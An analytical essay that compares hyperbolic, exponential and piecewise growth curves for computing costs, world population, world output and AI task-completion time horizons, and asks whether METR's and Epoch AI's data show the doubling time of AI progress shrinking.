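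There had been signs of a slowdown for some time. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, suspected that chip speeds had grown more slowly over the previous decade, although cloud computing and better software seemed to make up for it in many uses. A former chip designer, replying to the forum post with the 2023 list, noted that three successive hundredfold improvements in Wikipedia's price data had taken 6, 9 and 11 years, which implies that the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years. But AI Impacts considers Wikipedia's table unreliable because many of its figures have no source.

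The forum post defends Kurzweil's curve by arguing that recent data cover only one technology, the graphics chip, which is on the flat part of its S-curve. A new technology could bring computing back to the trend. That has happened before, but this time the new technology would have to improve unusually fast, because the formula's doubling time is already below 0.9 years and anything slower would fall further behind. The defence also makes the curve hard to refute unless Kurzweil's supporters say how far computing can fall behind the curve, and for how long, before they abandon it.

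### Why the curves agree for a century and then separate

Someone fitting curves in 2000 would have had little reason to prefer Kurzweil's. If they knew only the levels his formula gives for 1900, 1950 and 2000, a curve with a linearly rising growth rate, a hyperbola and a piecewise exponential with a break in 1950 could all pass exactly through those three points. The table shows the calculations per second that $1,000 buys on each curve.

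| Curve | 1925 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 | Doubling time in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise exponential | 0.003 | 54,000 | 2.5 billion | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.6 years |
| Linearly rising rate | 0.001 | 16,000 | 2.5 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 years |
| Exponentially rising rate | 0.001 | 11,000 | 2.5 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| Hyperbolic | 0.002 | 6,000 | 2.5 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.4 years |

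Between 1900 and 2000, the four curves never differ by more than a factor of about nine, although the level rises by more than 14 orders of magnitude. Even the largest gap is smaller than the 16-fold difference between two ways of counting the calculations of a single graphics card. But by 2023 the hyperbola is almost 500,000 times higher than the piecewise exponential.

The curves stay close together in the first century because we chose their parameters so that they pass through the same points. After 2000 they have no more points in common. The three smooth curves can have the same level, growth rate and acceleration on a given date. The differences between their logarithms then grow roughly with the cube of the time from that date, so forecasts twice as far ahead differ by about eight times as much.

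The 23 years of new data separate these curves better than the previous hundred years of data did. Chips on sale in 2023 offered between 5 × 10¹³ and 8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, which is between the piecewise exponential and the linearly rising rate. Three points taken from a formula are a rough substitute for the original data, and we could have put the break in the piecewise exponential in a different year. But the hyperbola misses by a factor of at least 29,000, which no choice of number format can explain.

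### What data would separate them

Apart from waiting, the most direct way to distinguish the curves is to measure the growth rate in three equally spaced periods. Each smooth curve implies a different middle rate for the same first and last rates. If the growth rate rises linearly, the middle rate is the average of the other two. If it rises exponentially, the middle rate is their geometric mean (the square root of their product). If growth is hyperbolic, the middle doubling time is the average of the other two doubling times.

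Suppose the growth rate triples, from one doubling a year to three. Halfway through the period, the rate is 2 if the rise is linear, 1.73 if it is exponential and 1.5 if it is hyperbolic. Telling the first two apart would require measuring growth to within a few per cent. If the rate rises tenfold instead, the halfway values are 5.5, 3.2 and 1.8, and even rough data could distinguish them. The amount of acceleration in the data therefore matters more than the number of data points, especially since nearby records share many of the same errors.

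*Halfway to the Singularity* uses real data from Hilbert and López's 2011 study of the world's total computing capacity. Capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, so its doubling time fell from 1.3 years to 1.1 and then to 1.0. Given the growth in the first and last periods, capacity should have grown 74-fold in the middle period if the growth rate rose linearly, 71-fold if it rose exponentially and 69-fold if it rose hyperbolically. The actual figure of 81 is further from all three predictions than they are from one another, so the data clearly show acceleration but can't be used to choose between the curves.

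Fitting a curve to data like these still produces an answer. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a satirical blog post from February 2026, fits hyperbolas to five measures related to AI and calculates the date of the singularity to the millisecond. For four of the measures, the fit keeps improving as the singularity moves further into the future, because a hyperbola is almost a straight line when its singularity is far away, so the "best" date is the last one the program tries. The only measure with a definite best date is the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, which tracks researchers' interest in the subject and not what the systems can do.

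Data on the causes of progress could help tell apart growth curves that fit the performance record equally well. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports that a later study by Nagy and others found two laws fitted past data equally well. Moore's law, in its general form, says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, while Wright's law says that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If production grows exponentially, both laws describe the same fall in costs, so testing which is right requires technologies whose production growth rate changes. Similarly, an acceleration that stops when research spending stops growing would be evidence against a loop in which technology speeds up its own progress.

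Measurements within single technologies would help distinguish smooth acceleration from a series of jumps. If Lienhard was right that each technology keeps its own constant rate, all six measures in the 2011 study should follow piecewise exponentials, because each spans several technologies. The single-technology measurements would have to cover long periods, because short stretches of a technology's record can look like S-curves that, as Singh and colleagues note, don't hold up in the long run.

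## World population and output: a doubling time that stopped shrinking

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* that made world population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and there are about 8.3 billion people. The formula was a hyperbola fitted to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

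N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes almost exactly half as long as the one before. The next doubling therefore takes about half the time left until the singularity. In 1960 the doubling time was 34 years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts it at about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

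The exact day was partly a joke. The best fit fell in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fit itself was serious and surprisingly good, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the population figures available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

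### When the formula failed

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the formula's main error was that its population predictions were too low. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994.

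But the growth rate had peaked long before, in 1963, at 2.28% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025). That rate implies a doubling time of 31 years. From the mid-1970s, population was growing more slowly than the formula required, but it was still above the formula's figure and didn't fall below it until the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked only the number of people would have noticed the break about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

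Counting billions also hides the slowdown in population growth. By Nielsen's figures, the world reached its first billion around 1800 and added the second in about 130 years. The next four took 29, 15, 13 and 12 years, so each billion arrived faster than the last until the end of the twentieth century, although the growth rate had been falling since the 1960s. The seventh took 13 years. The change is clearer in the doublings, which took about 130 years from one billion to two, about 44 from two to four, and about 49 from four to eight, if we use the 2023 date for eight billion in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

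Population now grows 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which gives a doubling time of 84 years. The UN projects that population will stop growing before it doubles, peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. The average may have fallen further since, as IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that people are probably now having too few children to replace themselves.

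Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula didn't allow for this, but the 1960 paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would keep population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster was being tongue-in-cheek and wanted to show that extrapolation fails when a system can regulate itself.

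### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster's reason for expecting hyperbolic growth was that people cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise account in 1993, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. **Output depends on technology and labour.** Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the last. If A is technology and P is population, output is A × P^α, where α is less than 1.
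2. **Population grows until people are back at subsistence.** If output per person rises above that level, more children survive and population increases until the gain is gone. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = ½, doubling the level of technology supports four times as many people.
3. **Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea.** Others can use an idea without using it up, so technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people: A′/A = gP, where g is a constant.
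4. **The loop closes.** Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so P′/P = gP/(1−α).

The population growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. Living standards never improve in this version because extra people absorb all the gains.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates that start with 125,000 people in 1 million BC. Population grew about 0.0003% a year at first and about 2% a year by the 1960s. In between, the growth rate rose roughly in line with population, by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. Von Foerster's formula implies almost the same figure, 0.55 points.

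A second test relies less on dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and some smaller islands. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. In 1500 the Old World had almost five people per square kilometre, the Americas fewer than 0.4 and Australia fewer than 0.03. On Flinders Island, between Australia and Tasmania, the population had died out. The ranking fits Kremer's theory well, but it covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

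One objection to the third step is that ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of technology divides research productivity by 2^β, as in Bloom and colleagues' equation, the population growth rate becomes proportional to P^(1 − β(1−α)). This rate still rises with population as long as β(1−α) is below 1, which means β below 2 when α = ½. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at above 3 for the modern US economy, and at that value the growth rate would fall as population rose. Early farmers may have found new ideas much more easily, so the estimate doesn't refute Kremer's account of history, but it is a reason to doubt that the same loop would still produce acceleration today.

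Kremer also explained why the loop might stop. In a fuller version of the model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children.

### Doublings of world output

World output grew faster than population after the Industrial Revolution because output per person was rising too. In 2017 Christiano listed how long each doubling of output since the year 0 had taken, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

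| Doubling ends in | Years taken (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| Unfinished in 2017 | more than 20 |

From the first doubling to the eighth, each took on average 45% less time than the one before. If that had continued after 1975, all later doublings would have taken 18 years in total, and output would have become infinite in about 1993. Instead, the next doubling took longer than the one before.

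The size of the slowdown depends on the data. Christiano used a version of DeLong's estimates that excludes the value of new kinds of goods and shows less growth than official statistics do. The latest doubling was quicker on official figures, but growth still slowed. The world economy grew nearly 6% a year in the mid-1960s and about 3.5% in the mid-2010s, although it had doubled almost three times in between. In earlier periods, growth had clearly sped up over that many doublings.

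### Hyperbola, eras or bad data

Researchers disagree about what kind of acceleration came before the slowdown. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that growth ran at a constant rate within each of a few eras, with fast transitions between them. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to support either view.

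| Reading | Doubling time in the past | What it suggests next |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous hyperbola (Kremer, Roodman) | Fell as population or output grew | Infinite output, with a median date of 2047 in Roodman's model |
| Separate eras (Hanson) | 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming, 6.3 for industry | Perhaps a new era within a century, with a doubling time of days |
| Early data unreliable (Garfinkel) | Unknown before about 1500, clearly shorter since | No forecast from the early figures |

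#### One continuous curve

The hyperbola is attractive because it explains slow growth in the Stone Age and fast growth in the twentieth century with a single mechanism. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years*, takes this idea furthest and claims that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of output, even in Britain. His main evidence is that the reciprocals of population and output fall along straight lines, but this is a weak test of the recent past. If output rises from 1 to 100, its reciprocal falls from 1 to 0.01, and an error of a factor of two at the end moves the point by at most 0.01, which is too little to see on the chart. Even Nielsen needs three separate hyperbolas, joined by two transitions, to cover two million years.

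The dates also differ. Von Foerster's hyperbola reaches infinity in 2026, while the one Nielsen fitted to world population reaches it around 2045 and his hyperbola for world output reaches it in 1979. Nielsen doesn't treat these dates as forecasts, because he says that both population and output began to depart from their curves around 1950. Roodman takes his result of 2047 as a sign that an economy with this feedback is unstable and could explode or collapse, rather than as a forecast.

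The past half-century is the best evidence against the continuous reading. If output followed the simplest hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, it would already be growing about 5% a year and accelerating. The random shocks in Roodman's model can account for some bad decades, but a slowdown that has lasted for two doublings looks more like a change in the mechanism. Output also rose faster during the Industrial Revolution than his model would have predicted from earlier data.

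*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) fits the fastest population growth in history, between 1929 and 1978, about equally well with a non-explosive curve and an explosive one, so those decades are weak evidence for either. The non-explosive curve is exp((t/τ)^1.52), where t is the time since the start of the period and τ is a constant. Its growth rate rises with the 0.52 power of time, more slowly than a straight line, and it never reaches infinity. The explosive curve comes from an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(KP), where P is population and K is a constant. That equation has a singularity, possibly as early as 2053.

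They call their equation the most general model of population growth because it can also describe the slowdown. But K has to change from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970, and nothing in the equation determines when or why it changes, so someone using it in 1965 could not have predicted the break.

#### A few eras

Hanson divides the same history into successive eras of exponential growth. In each era, output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and it grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the era before. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry comes from a fit in which the transition from farming was still under way. World output has never sustained that rate, and Hanson's later writing uses a doubling time of about 15 years.

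This reading fits recent history better than the hyperbola does. Under it, the growth rate should be constant within an era, and Lienhard found something similar in single technologies. If the next jump were as large as the last two, which were by factors of 60 to 250, a 15-year doubling time would fall to between three months and three weeks.

Christiano's list is the best objection. It contains doublings of 600, 200, 100, 40 and 40 years between the farming doubling time of about 900 years and the industrial one of 15, whereas a clean jump would have none in between. Christiano estimates that about half of history's doublings fall in the periods of rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson can answer that the change from 1570 to 1940 was still quick compared with a farming doubling time of 900 years. In any case, two past transitions are little evidence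 for predicting the size and date of a third.

#### Data that may support neither

Garfinkel objects that most figures for population and output before about 1500 are guesses, so some of the smoothness in the curves may come from how people filled in the gaps. The well-documented acceleration since then might be a single event, the transition to industry, rather than part of a longer pattern.

Published estimates put world population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC, 170 to 400 million in AD 1 and 425 to 540 million in 1500. The average doubling time could therefore have been anywhere from 1,200 to 2,400 years over the first ten thousand years, and from 900 to 17,000 years over the next 1,500. Depending on which estimates we choose, growth either accelerated after AD 1 or almost stopped. Combining the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, since each historian's own series is more consistent.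 The series Kremer used gives doubling times of 1,800 years for the first period and 1,100 for the second, but this modest acceleration is well within the disagreement between historians. Even for July 2026, the UN and Census Bureau figures differ by about 100 million people.

Garfinkel's doubts matter less over much longer periods. In Kremer's data, population doubled about five times in the 990,000 years before 10,000 BC, or once every 200,000 years. If the population in 10,000 BC were ten times larger than Kremer's figure, there would be 3.3 more doublings and the average doubling time would fall to about 120,000 years, still at least fifty times as long as under farming. The data are good enough to show that growth accelerated enormously, but not to show whether it followed a hyperbola or came in jumps.

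### Which link broke

In Kremer's loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. For most of history, richer societies had more surviving children, but in the twentieth century they began to have fewer. Output kept growing because people still produced ideas that raised it, but this growth no longer enlarged the population that produces ideas.

A doubling time can therefore shrink for centuries and then lengthen within a generation, even if growth hasn't reached a physical limit. Shortages of food and land didn't cause the slowdown in population growth that began in the 1960s. The slowdown was also hard to predict from data before 1960, because the link that later broke had held throughout that period.

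Countries made up for part of the loss by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research, which is how US research effort could rise 23-fold while population grew much less. That share can't rise above 100%, so it can't replace population growth forever. In *1960*, an essay based on a conversation with Christiano, Alexander (2019) adds that industrial machinery also compensated for slower population growth by raising output, but was a poor substitute for people who have ideas. He suggests that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers.

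Such a loop could run faster than the old one. In the essay's simple model, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the last, and population becomes infinite before 2000, but *1960* notes that real populations can't do much more than double every generation, however good their technology. Computers have no comparable waiting period, so a factory can double its output of chips without waiting twenty years.

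### Christiano's case for renewed acceleration

Christiano expects acceleration to resume. He accepts that forty years of slowing growth is a long time, but argues that extending those forty years indefinitely is a more speculative extrapolation than extending the longer trend. He thinks the recent trend seems like common sense only because we have lived through it.

He illustrated the idea with the world economy doubling in 20 years (ending in 2025), then in 10 (ending in 2035), 5, 2, 1 and half a year, with the last doubling complete by mid-2043. He had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, but he expected the economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years of 2017. A doubling between 2025 and 2035 would require average growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the recent rate, so the earliest version of his schedule will soon be easy to check.

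The forecast assumes that the old pattern came from feedback that can start again. If Garfinkel is right that the modern acceleration was a single transition, there may be no long-run trend to return to. The forecast also depends on machines replacing people in the feedback, since higher output no longer leads to a larger population. Christiano pointed to rapid progress in computing hardware, AI, robotics and energy, which could let output pay directly for more workers and researchers even if population is falling. Finally, the additional research by machines must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or the doubling time will lengthen anyway.

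## Whether the doubling time of AI progress is shrinking

Between 2019 and 2025, the length of the software tasks that AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months. Estimates of the doubling time for more recent models range from about three months to a little over four. The doubling time has therefore fallen, but it may have fallen only once, around 2024, and stayed constant since.

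### How METR measures time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR turns test results into hours of human work. The test tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
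2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon.
5. METR repeats this for models released over several years and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons.

On the fitted curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^b, where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon has even odds. If b is 1, a task twice as long has odds of one to two, or a 33% chance.

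The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times come from people who are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knows a project would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

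### One break or continuous shrinkage

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave three doubling times for different periods:

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

A single break in the trend would also produce this sequence of shrinking doubling times, because the periods overlap. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months from then until the end of 2025. A straight line fitted to models released at even intervals would give a doubling time of 5.5 months for 2019–2025, 3.5 months from 2023 and 3 months from 2024. The estimates shrink because each later period contains less of the seven-month trend.

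*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put METR's estimate of the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 but longer than the one for models since 2024. It confirms that growth is much faster than the old seven-month trend, but it doesn't show that the doubling time has fallen further.

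Periods that don't overlap are a better test. METR's January results include enough models for a rough version:

| Period | Change in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March to November 2023 (two versions of GPT-4) | 3.5 to 3.6 minutes | Almost no growth |
| November 2023 to February 2025 (GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3.6 to 60 minutes | 3.8 months |
| February to November 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) | 60 to 320 minutes | 3.7 months |

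These figures suggest that the doubling time changed once and then stayed about the same. However, they use only two models per period, so the result depends on which models are chosen. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. If the second period starts with GPT-4o, its doubling time is about 2.6 months, which would mean that growth slowed in 2025.

An earlier estimate, by contrast, suggested that the doubling time was gradually shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. But METR's figure for 2024 and 2025 together, which used the same tasks and included models released up to November, was 109 days, shorter than the estimate for either year. Adding a few models can clearly change the estimated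 trend.

#### What curve fitting adds

METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons much better than a hyperbola for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. That is evidence against continuous hyperbolic growth over the whole period, but only weak evidence about the current trend, because the data ended about a year after the probable break.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the newer data. It scores each model on how well the model predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores are nearly the same. The four curves are similar over the past, but their forecasts differ widely, as was also true of the accelerating curves fitted to a century of computing.

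A further problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

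The best models crossed this easy range between late 2023 and early 2025. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks, because a small gain in ability produced several doublings. Each doubling since then has required a larger gain. If the doubling time stayed the same through 2025, underlying ability may have improved faster than in 2024, even though the line on METR's chart was straight.

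Estimates for the newest models are less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours), which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean no growth since Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean a doubling every three weeks.

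The interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. Its November update added much longer tasks. This should help, but it also means the new results don't simply extend the old ones.

### How much depends on the tasks

In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks and retested many of the same models, which provides an unusually clear test of its measurements. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

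When METR re-estimated the doubling time using new tasks, its estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR had also changed its testing software and included fewer models, but it attributes the revised horizons mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The 34-day drop in the estimate for models since 2023 therefore doesn't reflect new progress in AI.

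The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. For the full period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR used the old horizons for the oldest models, which it hadn't retested.

METR's estimate of the post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 days a year later with the new ones. This drop doesn't show that progress is accelerating, because the tasks changed and the confidence intervals overlap (129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 for the new). To detect whether the doubling time is really shrinking, METR has to test old and new models on the same tasks.

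The statistical method can also affect the estimated trend. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at the recent pace it moves a model back by little more than a month. Because the correction affected recent models most, it also made the trend slightly less steep.

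#### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to do the tasks, but METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and the other 26 times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results.

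Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves moved much more:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more robust because a constant error cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles. The line on a logarithmic chart moves up, but its slope stays the same.

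An error that grows with task length would distort the estimated doubling time. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the long tasks would take an average professional longer than the recorded times. Suppose a one-hour task really takes one hour, but a task recorded as eight hours would take 16. The three recorded doublings would then be four real ones, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

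Such a bias could create a false acceleration only if it was stronger for some task lengths than others. Otherwise it would act like a change of units, which doesn't affect the slope. We can therefore trust the slope more than the number of hours, and a large change in slope more than a small one.

### Whether horizons must eventually accelerate

One argument for superexponential growth doesn't depend on past measurements. If AI systems come to match people at tasks of every length, their time horizon will be infinite. A time horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite, so the doubling time must shrink at some point.

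This works for a horizon that compares AI with people, but not necessarily for METR's. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an AI system could match their success rate at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon, because it would fail at most very long tasks.

A made-up example shows the difference. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, because METR's fitted curve becomes a straight line on that scale. Suppose a person starts at 2 for a one-minute task, which is an 88% chance, and loses 0.3 each time the task doubles in length. An AI system starts at 4, or 98%, but initially loses 0.5 per doubling. Its performance on longer tasks then improves:

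| Log-odds the AI loses per doubling | AI's 50% horizon | Length up to which the AI beats the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 hours | 17 hours |
| 0.4 | 17 hours | 17,000 hours |
| 0.3 | 172 hours | Every length |

The AI starts 2 points ahead and loses its lead after 2/(s − 0.3) doublings, where s is the number in the first column. That number of doublings goes to infinity as s approaches 0.3. The 50% horizon depends on 4/s, so it stays finite as long as the AI succeeds less often on longer tasks.

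The argument also leaves open when acceleration begins. Horizons could grow at a constant rate for years and accelerate only in the last few doublings before AI catches up with people. And the argument rests on a forecast that AI will match people on tasks of every length. It gives a reason to expect that a constant doubling time will eventually stop describing AI's progress relative to people, but it isn't evidence that the doubling time is shrinking now.

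### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a useful check on METR's results because it covers many more tests (37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). ECI rises roughly in step with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a faster rise in ECI means a shorter doubling time.

Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It estimated that the pace increased by 90% starting in April 2024. In METR's time horizons, it found a 40% increase starting in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, a much smaller change than METR's own later estimates imply.

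Both measures therefore show that progress sped up in 2024, but they give different dates and sizes for the speed-up. Fithian may be right that the easy stretch in METR's tasks exaggerated it, but that can't explain why ECI, an index built from dozens of other tests, sped up as well.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. The leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This comparison reflects a difference in the kind of model as well as the period.

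A new training method is a plausible cause of a single break in the trend, and its effect could fade. AI companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up most of that power. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning's share may already be too high to double again.

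The straight lines in ECI may be partly artificial too. As dprkay points out, people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks. If the difficulty of each new test increases by about as much as the latest models have improved, progress will tend to look steady.

### Whether Anthropic's progress doubled in pace

The best evidence for a second speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much the company's AI systems were speeding up its research. METR used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, on public and unreleased models.

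AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR concluded overall that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

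The doubling time varies widely across this range. A capability that had been doubling every four months would now double about every three months at 1.3 times the pace, every two months at twice the pace, and about every 40 days at three times the pace.

METR's November estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, doesn't show anything like a halving. But the estimate comes from public models, and any line fitted through models from before and after October 2025 averages the rates of progress in the two periods. It is therefore weak evidence against a recent speed-up inside one company.

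Epoch AI's break in 2024 and METR's in 2025 also allow a rough test of whether the growth rate is rising linearly or exponentially. If we set the rate before April 2024 at 1, Epoch AI's result raises it to 1.9. If the rate is rising linearly, a second break would add another 0.9 and bring it to 2.8, about 1.5 times the previous rate. If it is rising exponentially, the second break would multiply the rate by 1.9 again. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both factors, so it can't distinguish between them. Even a narrower range couldn't settle the question, because ECI covers the whole industry and AECI covers only Anthropic.

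#### What Anthropic redacted

METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could remove non-public information before publication, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

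The cause of the speed-up is difficult to check. According to Cotra, METR thinks a mix of causes may have started it, but that AI is probably by far the main reason it has continued. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. Mowshowitz writes that it also redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion that no bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. But two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in research labour also depends on attributing the speed-up to AI.

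METR's conclusion deserves more weight than the public chart alone would justify, because its staff saw the unpublished data. Other researchers can't use those data to tell whether any speedup came from a feedback loop, a larger workforce or a new training method, which would have very different effects on the next doubling.

#### A jump and a smaller change in slope

The AECI chart may instead show a one-time jump in Anthropic's scores when it introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. Such a jump would make progress look faster in any period that contains it, but wouldn't shorten later doublings.

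The internal models make it hard to argue that the scores jumped with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from the public models alone. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

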